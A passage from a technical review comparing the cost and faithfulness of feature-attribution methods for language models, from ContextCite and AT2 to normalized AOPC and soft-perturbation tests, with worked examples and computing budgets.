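| News summaries (CNN/DM) | Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| Questions (SQuAD) | Llama-3-8B | 56.4 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's method for long inputs, had at least as many model calls as C-LIME but did worse in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset. Leave-one-out came within 4 per cent of C-LIME in all eight. For these tasks, a researcher with fixed computing power could cover at least five times as many examples by using leave-one-out.

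Monteiro Paes and colleagues also asked two models to rank the parts of the input by their importance to the summary each had just written. MExGen's rankings did better on the same deletion test. For the 8-billion-parameter Granite 3.3 on XSUM, the areas were 18.9 for C-LIME and 9.5 for the model's own ranking. The gap was much smaller for DeepSeek-V3 on CNN/DM, at 14.1 and 13.5. The test favours MExGen because it measures changes in the output the same way MExGen does when computing its scores.

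MExGen can also work with closed models that return only text. For these models, it compares the output after each ablation with the original, for example with BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. This takes longer because the model has to generate a new output for every ablation.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues showed 88 machine learning practitioners news articles highlighted to show attribution scores, along with the model's summaries. They asked which scores better explained how the model had produced the summary, and 57 per cent of participants chose those based on BERTScore, while 35 per cent chose those based on log-probability. In the automated tests, log-probability had performed best across different measures of the output. The participants couldn't see what the model had used, so their answers show how plausible the explanations seemed to them. The researchers acknowledge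 that the study measured perceptions.

### What coarse units hide

Coarse-to-fine methods can discard important text in the first round. Suppose one sentence in a paragraph gives a bridge's opening year as 1932 and another gives it as 1930. If the first raises the log-probability of "1932" by 2 and the second lowers it by 2, removing the whole paragraph may change nothing. The paragraph then scores zero, so the method never tests its sentences. The correlation of 0.97 on HotpotQA suggests that this was rare there, but those documents are mostly unrelated to the question and seldom support two different answers.

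Any leave-one-out test can also miss facts that appear in two paragraphs. Liu and colleagues recommend removing duplicates first, which works for copied passages but is harder when a fact is reworded. Removing a sentence can also change the meaning of others. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "He" refers to John instead of Charlie.

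Many self-explanation studies can't use these savings because their questions are too short. The hamburger question is a single sentence, so sentence-level attribution would give it one score. ContextCite can treat words as sources, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that its scores predicted the effects of ablations less well on DROP, a dataset of questions about short passages. They suggest this is because an answer may depend on many words, which makes the weights less sparse, and because words depend on one another more than sentences do.

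### When a small model is a poor substitute

Proxy modelling assumes that two models rely on the same text. Liu and colleagues tested this with proxies from other model families, such as Mistral 7B in place of Llama 70B. These proxies were still useful but somewhat less accurate than proxies from the same family.

A proxy from the same family can also fail if the large model learned more facts in training. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model learned the bridge's opening date. Removing the sentence that gives the date would barely change its answer, so that sentence should score close to zero. A 1-billion-parameter model that never learned the date would have to rely on the article, so the sentence would get a high score. This difference doesn't show up on questions about obscure facts, because both models then need the text.

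This makes proxies risky for testing self-explanations, because a smaller model may not share the habit or bias that led to the original model's answer. The researcher could use a proxy to choose which sentences to test, as long as the final scores come from the original model.

### Sentences that matter together

ContextCite shares LIME's assumption that each part of the text adds a fixed amount, regardless of which other parts are present. Suppose the bridge article mentions the opening date twice, and the logit-scaled probability of the answer is 2 if at least one mention remains and −2 if neither does. The best linear fit gives each mention a weight of 2.

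| Mentions left in | Actual value | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 3 |
| One | 2 | 1 |
| Neither | −2 | −1 |

Unlike leave-one-out, the fit identifies both sentences, but it explains only 67 per cent of the variation. That falls to 43 per cent with three mentions and 16 per cent with five. More ablations don't help, because no linear model can do better. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend setting aside a few ablations to check how well the fitted model predicts them.

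Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, estimate the effects of combinations as well. Their example is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", in which methods that score single words credit "never" and "fails" separately and miss that they form a double negative. SPEX describes the output as a sum with one term for each set of words or sentences. For the two mentions of the date, with $a$ and $b$ equal to 1 if a mention remains and 0 if it doesn't, the sum is

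$$f = 1 - (-1)^a - (-1)^b - (-1)^{a+b}$$

The last term belongs to the pair, and including it makes the fit exact.

The bridge article's 40 sentences can form about a trillion sets, so SPEX depends on nearly all the terms being close to zero. It chooses masks that add the terms together in groups, most of which contain at most one large term. It then changes the masks in patterns taken from error-correcting codes, which engineers use to recover messages from noisy signals. As the masks change, the large term in a group changes sign in a way that identifies its sentences.

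SPEX needs about $C\,2^b\,t \log_2 n$ masks for $n$ units. With Kang and colleagues' settings of $C = 3$, $b = 8$ and $t = 5$, the bridge article needs about 20,000 masks, more than 600 times as many as with ContextCite. On inputs of up to about 1,000 units, SPEX reconstructed model outputs up to 20 per cent more faithfully than methods that don't model interactions. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the number of masks may be too high for many uses and that the method can fail if many interactions matter.

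*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of masks about tenfold. It uses the observation that important interactions usually contain smaller important ones. In a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, over 80 per cent of the sets made by dropping one member from a top interaction were also among the strongest. ProxySPEX therefore fits gradient boosted trees, which are small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, to the masked outputs and extracts the interactions from them. This works well when large interactions contain important smaller ones, but it could miss words that matter only as a pair.

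Butler and colleagues used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ masks, which would be about 430 to 1,700 for the bridge article. ProxySPEX predicted outputs roughly 15 to 25 per cent better than the Lasso, and the gap widened as the number of masks grew, because the Lasso stopped improving. The original SPEX was competitive with the Lasso only at the upper end of this range of mask counts.

The prompts in the Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank have about 80 scored tokens, so ProxySPEX would need roughly 1,000 to 4,000 masks for each answer or explanation. That is two to eight times the 500 masks that Admoni and colleagues used for LIME. Under the same assumptions, the whole bank would take about 800 to 3,200 GPU hours.

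## Attention weights as a cheap signal

The methods described so far all need extra forward or backward passes through the model for each output they score. Attention weights don't, because the model already computes them while generating text. For each new token, every attention head assigns a weight to each token already in the text.

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, so it computes 1,024 attention weights for each pair of a new token and an earlier one. For the 800-token bridge article and a 100-token answer, that comes to about 82 million weights, or 164 megabytes at two bytes each. Fast implementations such as FlashAttention never store these weights, but a researcher can recompute them from the model's saved intermediate results.

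### Whether attention explains a prediction

Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about how to interpret these weights. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace found that attention weights correlated poorly with gradients and other measures of importance. They also found that changing the weights often left the model's output nearly the same. Suppose a classifier puts 0.8 of its attention on "superb" and labels a film review positive. If it still labels the review positive after someone moves the 0.8 to "the", the prediction didn't depend on the high weight on "superb".

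Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had picked the substitute weights separately for each example while keeping the rest of the model fixed, so a trained model might never produce such weights. They trained whole models to make predictions similar to the original model's with very different attention weights. Then they used both the original and the new weights to guide a simpler model that read each word without its context. The new weights were worse guides, which suggests that the original weights did contain information about which words mattered.

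The two results are compatible. A high weight doesn't prove that a word influenced the output, but the weights aren't arbitrary. They are useful for attribution to the extent that they predict the effect of removing text. In the ContextCite experiments, the average weight over all heads predicted this effect well for some models and badly for others.

### Learning which heads to trust

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) suggest that averaging fails because heads do different jobs. They gave Phi-3.5-mini a football report and asked for the length of a player's shortest field goal. When the model listed his three field goals, one head gave high weights to the three distances in the report, while two others gave high weights to unrelated text.

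Their method, AT2 (short for Attribution with Attention), learns one coefficient for each head. If $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the total weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the tokens of source $s$, averaged over the output tokens, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the head's coefficient, the score is

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s)$$

Suppose a model with two heads answers the question about the bridge's opening date, and the learned coefficients are 2 for the first head and 0.1 for the second.

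| Sentence | First head | Second head | Plain average | AT2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gives the opening date | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 1.21 |
| gives the toll prices | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.27 |

The average ranks the tolls first, and AT2 ranks the opening date first. The coefficients come from ablations:

1. The model responds to 2,000 training prompts, and the researcher records the attention weights.
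2. For each response, the researcher runs 32 random ablations, each hiding about half of the sources, and measures the probability of the original text.
3. For each ablation, the researcher adds up the scores of the sources that remain. An optimiser adjusts the coefficients until these sums correlate as closely as possible with the logit-scaled probabilities.
4. To attribute a new output, the researcher applies the finished coefficients to its attention weights, without any ablations.

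AT2 learns which sources matter more, but not how far the log-probability would fall without them, because a correlation does not depend on scale. This is enough for comparing an answer with its explanation, since Spearman correlation and cosine similarity do not depend on scale either.

### How well AT2 predicts ablations

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry tested AT2 on 400 examples from each of six datasets. On four of them, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini summarised documents or answered questions about them. On the other two, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B wrote out its reasoning before answering questions, and AT2 scored the sentences or tokens of that reasoning. The researchers measured the drop in log-probability after removing the five highest-scored sources, and the linear datamodeling score.

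AT2 performed about as well as ContextCite's procedure with 32 to 256 ablations per example. It consistently beat gradients and the plain average of attention weights, and the average did quite poorly on Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients learned from a general dataset worked about as well as those learned from the task in question, so a researcher may not need to retrain AT2 for every dataset.

These tests measure almost exactly what AT2 is trained to do, which is to predict the effect of hiding text. An experiment on HotpotQA, which mixes the two passages each question needs with irrelevant ones, provides a more independent check. When Llama and the other models answered from only the passages that AT2 scored highest, their answers improved more than with passages chosen by plain averaging or by 32 ablations. This shows that AT2 finds useful passages, although a useful passage didn't necessarily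 influence the original answer.

Attention weights are also a limited signal for testing self-explanations because they help produce probabilities for all possible next tokens, not only the one the model writes. If a model gives "have fun" a probability of 0.5 and "tasty" 0.4, some heads may put weight on "hamburger" because it supports "tasty". AT2 could then give "hamburger" a high score for the answer "have fun". A negative coefficient doesn't fix this, because it applies to every word the head gives weight to, whichever answer that word supports. AT2 also scores each source separately, so it misses effects that depend on combinations of sources.

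For Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, AT2 took less than half as long as one forward pass and an eighth as long as one backward pass, even when it had to recompute the attention weights. If the weights are already stored, AT2 only has to compute a weighted sum.

### When the training pays for itself

Training AT2 takes 2,000 × 32 = 64,000 forward passes. For an 8-billion-parameter model and 800-token inputs, that is a little over an hour on one GPU at 200 trillion operations per second. If training costs $A$ passes and each later attribution saves $b$ passes compared with another method, the training pays for itself after

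$$n = \frac{A}{b}$$

attributions. The table counts an AT2 attribution as half a pass and assumes that training and test inputs have the same length. The other methods are scoring a 60-token question, except for ContextCite, which always uses 32 ablations here.

| Method that AT2 replaces | Passes per attribution | Passes saved | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, 500 masks | 500 | 499.5 | 128 |
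| SHAP, 121 subsets | 121 | 120.5 | 531 |
| Integrated gradients, 25 steps | 75 | 74.5 | 859 |
| Leave-one-out | 61 | 60.5 | 1,058 |
| ContextCite | 32 | 31.5 | 2,032 |
| AttnLRP | 3 | 2.5 | 25,600 |

AT2's break-even point against ContextCite is close to the number of training examples, because both methods use 32 ablations per example. Against AttnLRP, the break-even point is so high that saving compute would rarely be enough reason to use AT2. The calculation assumes that AT2 is as accurate as the method it is compared with, which nobody has shown on short multiple-choice questions like those in the Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank.

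If AT2 did work on such questions, it would take far fewer passes than LIME. The bank requires about 129,000 attributions per model. LIME takes 64 million passes for these, while AT2 would take about 128,000, half of them for training.

A study of many models saves much less, because it has to train AT2 again for each one. Each coefficient belongs to a particular head, and the head in the same position in another model may have a different function. The overall pattern also varies, with the largest coefficients mostly in the middle layers in Phi-3.5-mini but spread more evenly in Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B. For $M$ models with $n$ attributions each, the total saving is $M(nb - A)$, so adding models doesn't help if $n$ is below the break-even point.

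Parcalabescu and Frank's study needed 1,000 attributions per model, two for each of 500 examples. With 60-token questions, SHAP would take 121,000 passes per model and AT2 about 64,500. Across all eleven models, AT2 would need a little over half as many passes as SHAP. If AT2 needed separate training for each task, it would need more than twice as many passes as SHAP.

### NormXLogit needs no training

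Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2025), in *NormXLogit*, propose a method, first released in 2024, that takes one forward pass and has no coefficients to learn. It multiplies two numbers for each token:

$$\text{score}_i = \lVert x_i^{0} \rVert \times \text{logit}_{c}\bigl(x_i^{L}\bigr)$$

The first factor is the length of the token's embedding $x_i^0$, which tends to be greater for rarer, more informative words. To get the second, the researcher feeds the token's vector after the last layer, $x_i^L$, to the model's output layer as if it represented the whole text, and takes the logit for the predicted class $c$. For example, a word with an embedding of length 2 and a logit of 3 for "positive" scores 2 × 3 = 6.

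The table gives some results for Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned for each task. Each number is the drop in the model's probability for its prediction after deleting the highest-scored tokens, averaged over different cut-offs.

| Method | Film reviews (SST-2) | Sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | Questions (QNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.256 | 0.421 | 0.284 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.220 | 0.448 | 0.336 |
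| Logit alone | 0.341 | 0.518 | 0.378 |
| NormXLogit | 0.341 | 0.519 | 0.363 |

NormXLogit beats integrated gradients throughout, but embedding length adds almost nothing on this model. The comparison puts the gradient methods at a disadvantage. Abbasi and colleagues summed the absolute values of each token's gradient scores, which removes the sign, so a word that counted against the prediction could rank near the top even though deleting it would make the model more confident. This may help explain why integrated gradients did worse than random on film reviews.

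The NormXLogit paper leaves out ablation methods such as LIME on the grounds that gradients are more faithful. On BERT, NormXLogit lost on all three tasks to DecompX, a method designed for that kind of model. The scores on film reviews were 0.423 for NormXLogit and 0.574 for DecompX. NormXLogit was also weaker on the sufficiency test, which keeps only the highest-scored tokens.

NormXLogit took 0.36 to 0.38 seconds for inputs of 40 to 512 tokens, while the time for integrated gradients rose from 0.82 to 1.79 seconds. Since NormXLogit's time barely changed with input length, most of it was probably fixed overhead.

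The evidence covers classification, similarity ratings and filling in a masked word, but not free-text explanations. The method would be awkward to apply to generated text, because a left-to-right model uses the final vector at "friends" to predict the next word. The logit for "have" at that position therefore partly measures whether "have" would fit after "friends", rather than how much "friends" contributed to a later answer.

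### A surrogate for models seen only as text

AT2 and NormXLogit both need a model's internal values, so neither works on closed models. ESCI, the method in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026), uses only prompts and responses. It collects responses from the target model and trains a small surrogate model that gives each prompt-response pair a number called its energy, $E$. Training lowers the energy of real pairs and raises it for mismatched ones, such as part of a prompt with part of a response to another prompt.

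A second small network, the interpreter, then learns to choose the prompt sentences behind a given response sentence $y$. It assigns each prompt sentence a value between 0 and 1, and training minimises

$$E(x_{\text{chosen}}, y) - E(x_{\text{rest}}, y) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

where $m_i$ is the value for sentence $i$. The chosen sentences should fit the response, the rest should not, and the last term discourages choosing too many. After training, the interpreter needs no further calls to the target model.

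Training ESCI takes 20,000 calls. Rezaee and colleagues compare this with 1,000 calls per prompt for LIME, so ESCI uses fewer calls in total after 20 prompts. But their prompts average only about 15 sentences, so leave-one-out would need about 16 calls per prompt, and ESCI would use fewer only after 1,250 prompts. With 32 ablations per prompt, as in ContextCite, the threshold would be 625 prompts.

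The larger problem is that the surrogate mostly learns which sentences go together, not what happens when one is missing. An optional step queries the target model with shortened prompts, but Rezaee and colleagues found it unnecessary on their benchmarks. They tested faithfulness on WikiBio, where Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B wrote biographies from lists of facts. Each score below is how well a target sentence was preserved when the model received only the chosen facts, minus how well it was preserved with only the others. One measure checks whether the new biography implies the sentence, and the other uses the sentence's log-likelihood.

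| Method | Llama, implied | Gemma, implied | Llama, log-likelihood | Gemma, log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −0.244 | −0.283 | −0.180 | −0.130 |
| Model's own ranking | 0.066 | 0.289 | −0.147 | 0.014 |
| Matching words | 0.060 | 0.180 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.228 | 0.124 | 0.204 |
| LIME, text only | 0.131 | 0.250 | 0.421 | 0.421 |

ESCI did much better than chance, but LIME beat it in every column. Rezaee and colleagues say that ESCI outperforms the target models' own explanations, yet Gemma's ranking of the facts scored higher than ESCI on the first measure, which they treat as the gold standard. Simple word matching between the facts and the biography did far better on log-likelihood, probably because biographies repeat the facts almost word for word.

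For GPT-4o-mini, the only closed model it attributed, the ESCI study measured plausibility, by checking whether ESCI's choices agreed with those of other language models, but didn't test faithfulness. Each surrogate is also specific to one task and one model, so a broad study would need even more training runs than with AT2.

### A language model built for attribution

Madsen and colleagues go further and change the language model's training. They call an attribution faithful only if its scores predict the effect of an intervention within a set tolerance, and if training prepared the model for that kind of intervention. Most models never learned to treat padding tokens or ellipses as missing text, a weakness of ablation that the second condition addresses.

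Their model, Steerling-8B, learns by filling in masked tokens, so a mask comes to mean that there is no information at that position. It also routes each prediction through a layer of concepts, including more than 33,000 with human-readable labels such as topics or tones. The logit of an output token is an exact sum:

$$\text{logit} = \text{labelled concepts} + \text{unlabelled concepts} + \text{remainder}$$

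If the concept "sports" contributes 1.5 to a token's logit, removing that contribution lowers the logit by exactly 1.5. The forward pass already computes this contribution, so finding the effect doesn't require an ablation.

Scoring the words of the prompt still takes a lot of computation, because Madsen and colleagues use integrated gradients, which need a series of forward and backward passes for every new output. The method starts from the mask's embedding and moves toward the real token's. Training shows the model only one or the other, so the mixtures between them may be unfamiliar, although Madsen and colleagues say that training covered these states. Integrated gradients also don't guarantee that a word's score equals the effect of masking that word alone. The four interpretability measures they define evaluate the concepts, not the scores for input words.

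Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on about 1.35 trillion tokens, which would take roughly 90,000 GPU hours under the assumptions used for AT2. Any model of this size would need most of that compute, and the concept layer accounts for only 4 per cent of the parameters. However, the training data also needed concept labels. Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance is within about 10 per cent of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Training Steerling-8B doesn't improve attributions for those other models, so testing Llama's explanations still requires a method that works on Llama.

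## Testing whether a cheap attribution is faithful

A researcher who replaces LIME with a method that takes three passes needs to know how much accuracy is lost. Comparing the new scores with another method's is weak evidence, because even LIME and integrated gradients disagree. Most papers therefore use a deletion test. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) shows that the test's scores can't be used to rank models. *Grad-ELLM* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows that a newer version of the test gives higher scores to attribution methods that keep more of the text.

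### Perfect attributions with different scores

The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) removes the tokens one at a time and averages the drop in the output over all the steps. If $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_N$ is the order of removal, then

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[f(x) - f(x_{\setminus \{r_1,\dots,r_i\}})\bigr]$$

Removing the highest-scored tokens first gives comprehensiveness (higher is better), and removing the lowest-scored first gives sufficiency (lower is better).

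Two of Edin and colleagues' toy models only add up contributions from four words. Model A adds 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and model B adds 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. These numbers are the true attributions, so no method could produce more faithful ones.

| Words removed, most important first | Drop in A | Drop in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.90 |

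In the opposite order, the averages are 0.50 for A and 0.35 for B. B scores better on both measures only because it relies mostly on one word.

The problem is worse when a model's output depends on combinations of words. Suppose model C outputs 0.7 if at least one of the first two words is present, plus 0.3 if at least one of the last two is. Model D uses the same weights but adds each one only if both words in the pair are present. Across all possible orders of removal, C's AOPC ranges from 0.325 to 0.6 and D's from 0.65 to 0.925, so the best ranking for C scores lower than the worst ranking for D.

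Real models also differ in the highest AOPC they can attain. On short Yelp reviews, this maximum averaged about 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that compare AOPC across models, and suspect that some of those studies' conclusions are wrong.

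### Finding the limits

Their remedy, Normalized AOPC, rescales each score by the lowest and highest values that any order of removal could produce for that model and input:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

(The paper's equation subtracts the maximum in the numerator, but the algorithm correctly subtracts the minimum.) Models A and B now both get 1 for comprehensiveness and 0 for sufficiency.

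The limits are hard to find. A 12-token text has 479 million possible orders, and Edin and colleagues say an exact search needs one forward pass for each. Many orders pass through the same subsets, so storing the output for each subset would cut the search to 4,096 passes. But long texts have too many subsets for this to work, as with exact Shapley values.

They use beam search for those. It starts with single tokens, keeps the $B$ most promising partial orders, extends each by every remaining token, and again keeps the best $B$. One search looks for the maximum and another for the minimum, which together take about $BN^2$ passes, compared with $N$ for an ordinary AOPC score. With $B = 5$, a 100-token text needs about 50,000 passes. For BERT, which has 110 million parameters, this took around a minute on an A100 GPU, and texts of 512 tokens took about ten minutes each.

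A beam of 5 gave stable limits on four of the five datasets. AG-News, a set of short news items, needed a beam of 1,000, which takes about 1.4 million passes for a typical 37-word item, perhaps because some of its words affect the prediction only when they are removed together, so a narrow search discards them too early.

Edin and colleagues tested twelve small models, all built on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2. The table gives the Kendall correlation between rankings before and after normalisation, where 1 means the order stayed the same.

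| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Methods, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Normalisation usually changed the ranking of models more than the ranking of attribution methods, except for sufficiency on SNLI. The figures for SNLI and AG-News come from only three models each, so swapping two models has a large effect. Some differences between models remained after normalisation. On Yelp, the best attribution method scored 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, perhaps because the RoBERTa model combines words in ways that attribution methods can't represent.

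A researcher can therefore usually skip the search when choosing an attribution method for one model, but not when claiming that attributions are more faithful for one model than for another.

### When keeping more words looks like accuracy

An ordinary deletion test uses only the order of the scores. Soft-perturbation tests also use their size. They treat each score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping that word, and measure how far the model's next-token probabilities move. The distance they use, the Hellinger distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap:

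$$D = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_{i}\bigl(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{p'_i}\bigr)^2}$$

Let $D_{\text{keep}}$ be the distance when high-scored words tend to stay, $D_{\text{remove}}$ the distance when they tend to go, and $D_0$ the distance when every word goes. Then

$$\text{soft sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\; D_0 - D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0} \qquad \text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{D_{\text{remove}}}{D_0}$$

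Higher is better for both, unlike in the ordinary sufficiency test.

Suppose only "superb" matters in a ten-word film review. One method gives it a score of 0.9 and every other word 0.1, so the soft sufficiency test keeps 1.8 words on average and keeps "superb" 90 per cent of the time. Another method gives every word 0.95, which doesn't identify the word that matters, yet it does better on soft sufficiency because the test keeps "superb" 95 per cent of the time. Soft comprehensiveness has the same flaw, because it removes more words when scores are high.

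Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ words:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

With $\pi = 0.5$, the uninformative method keeps "superb" half the time. The informative method needs an $\alpha$ of about 0.35, which raises its probability of keeping "superb" to 96 per cent and of keeping each of the other words to 45 per cent. The test repeats this for 19 values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and measures the area under the resulting curve.

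The results below come from the first version of the paper, which presented an attribution method called Grad-ELLM as its main contribution. The revised version presents the evaluation framework instead. In each layer, Grad-ELLM multiplies a token's value vector by the gradient of the output's logit and by a loosened attention weight, then adds up the results and sets negative totals to zero. To loosen the weights, it replaces softmax with a rescaling to between 0 and 1, which spreads the scores over more words.

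Huang and Chan tested a Llama and a Mistral model on film reviews from IMDb and SST2, yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, questions about stories from TellMeWhy, and biographies from WikiBio. The table shows the soft sufficiency results for Llama on IMDb. The two right-hand columns use different scales, so only their orderings can be compared.

| Method | Words kept | Original score | Corrected area |
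|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.572 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.557 |
| Layer gradient × activation | 19 | 0.091 | 0.384 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.412 |
| Plain gradients | 21 | 0.087 | 0.420 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.401 |
| Gradient × input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.384 |
| Last-layer attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.526 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.398 |

Attention rises from eighth to third, and layer gradient × activation falls from third to joint last. Random scores stay second, which is worrying. On Llama, they beat all seven established methods on both soft measures, averaged over the five datasets. On Mistral, they have the best soft comprehensiveness on every dataset. Huang and Chan suggest that Mistral's attention design spreads the model's reliance over many words, but that wouldn't explain the Llama results.

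The ordinary tests in the paper's appendix point to a problem with the corrected soft measures. Value Zeroing, an ablation method that blanks one token's value vectors at a time, came first on both film-review datasets when Huang and Chan removed words from Llama's input in order of their scores, and again when they added them back. Averaged over the same datasets, it came last on both corrected soft measures. Random scores did worst in the ordinary test that added words back. Huang and Chan argue that soft tests reward scores that work as probabilities of importance, not just a correct order. That aim is defensible, but a measure of importance should still rank most real methods above random scores.

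Dividing by $D_0$ can also distort the average. If a model gives nearly the same answer to an empty prompt as to the full one, $D_0$ is tiny, and a few such examples can dominate the result. Grad-ELLM's soft comprehensiveness for Llama on BoolQ was 2.46, so removing part of the text appeared to change the output more than twice as much as removing all of it. Normalized AOPC can have a similar problem when its maximum and minimum are nearly equal.

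### Six models and three tasks

*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) still used the uncorrected soft test. It compared its method with nine others on three tasks, using six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. This coverage is typical of papers that propose an attribution method.

Noiser adds random noise to a token's embedding instead of deleting the token. For each token, it searches for the largest amount of noise that leaves the model's prediction unchanged. It then applies the smallest of these amounts to each token in turn and uses the drop in the prediction's probability as the token's score. The search has 10 steps, and the method uses 10 noise vectors. If it repeats the search for each vector, a 60-token prompt takes about 6,600 passes, compared with 61 for leave-one-out. If the vectors share one search per token, it takes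 about 1,200.

Short prompts kept the amount of computation manageable. The first task asked the model to complete facts such as "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of", and the second asked for a single related word after a distracting sentence. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues kept only the prompts that a model completed correctly, which left 661 to 875 of the 1,208 facts in the first task and 140 to 209 of the 573 examples in the second. The third task was to continue WikiBio texts by ten tokens.

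Noiser had the highest average faithfulness on all three tasks. On the factual prompts, it scored 1.81, while the best competitor scored 0.59. Each figure is the sum, over the two soft measures, of the logarithm of how much better the method does than random scores. Nobody has rescored the results with the correction, so part of Noiser's lead could come from keeping or removing more words. Eight of the ten methods also have identical results, to four decimal places, for the two Gemma models on the second task. This is almost certainly a copying error, so the evidence covers fewer than the 18 combinations of model and task that the paper lists.

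A separate check uses only the order of the scores. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama the highest-scored half of the words and asked it to guess the completion. It succeeded 51 per cent of the time with words chosen by occlusion (another name for leave-one-out) and 45 per cent with words chosen by Noiser. They call this a test of plausibility, because a different model does the guessing. Still, the result gives no reason to use Noiser, which needs at least 20 times as many passes as occlusion.

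### Text that the model has never seen

A more basic problem with all these tests is that the model's confidence may drop because a text with gaps is unlike its training data, not because the missing words mattered. A text can look odd to a person and still resemble the training data, as masked sentences do for BERT, which was trained on text with mask tokens.

GPT-2 has no mask token, so Edin and colleagues had to replace removed words with the token that marks the end of a text. All the attribution methods then scored about the same on GPT-2. Edin and colleagues suspect that an end marker in the middle of a sentence disrupts the model whichever word it replaces. If so, the test can't separate good attributions from bad ones. Most current chat models also lack a mask token.

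Researchers designed soft perturbation partly to avoid this problem, but the version in *Grad-ELLM* still blanks out whole words, which it chooses at random. *Noiser* zeroes only some of the numbers in each embedding. It isn't clear that a partly erased embedding is any closer to the inputs the model was trained on than a missing one.

A method proposed in 2024 replaces the high-scored words with others that keep the text fluent. For the hamburger question, "with friends" might become "before a meeting". If "friends" drove the answer, "have fun" should then become less likely. Another model has to write each edit, which is slow. If that model is as large as the one under test, reading the question and writing a new version takes about as many operations as two forward passes, so writing and testing each edit takes the equivalent of about three passes instead of one. The result also depends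 on the replacement, since "before a meeting" introduces another motive.

Some tests retrain the model so that altered text resembles its training data. Huang and Chan list one called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which masks the highest-scored parts of the data, retrains the model and measures how much its performance falls. Wiegreffe and colleagues used the same idea to compare the words that influence T5's answers with those that influence its explanations.

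Retraining means training a new model for each attribution method at each cut-off. With 10,000 training examples, three rounds of training and five cut-offs, each method requires the equivalent of 450,000 forward passes. For an 8-billion-parameter model and 200-token inputs, that takes about two GPU hours, though standard training of a model this size needs more memory than one 80-gigabyte GPU has. Computing the attributions can take more GPU time than the training, because the researcher must first score all 10,000 training examples. With LIME, that takes 5 million forward passes, or 22 GPU hours.

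The larger objection to retraining is that it changes the model. If "friends" is missing from the training data, the new model may learn to rely on "hamburger" instead, and its accuracy may hardly fall. The small drop would show that the data contained another clue, but not that the original model ignored "friends". Retraining is therefore a poor test for a study of how a particular model explains its own answers.

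An objection raised in 2026 is that a model may answer from memory no matter what the researcher deletes. Neither fluent edits nor retraining on masked prompts addresses this. If the model already knows the opening date in the bridge article, every attribution gets a low comprehensiveness score, even a faithful one that scores every sentence near zero. A simple precaution is to ask each question once without the article and set aside those the model still answers confidently. This takes one pass per question, but it may leave a small and unusual set of questions.

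### What evaluation adds to the bill

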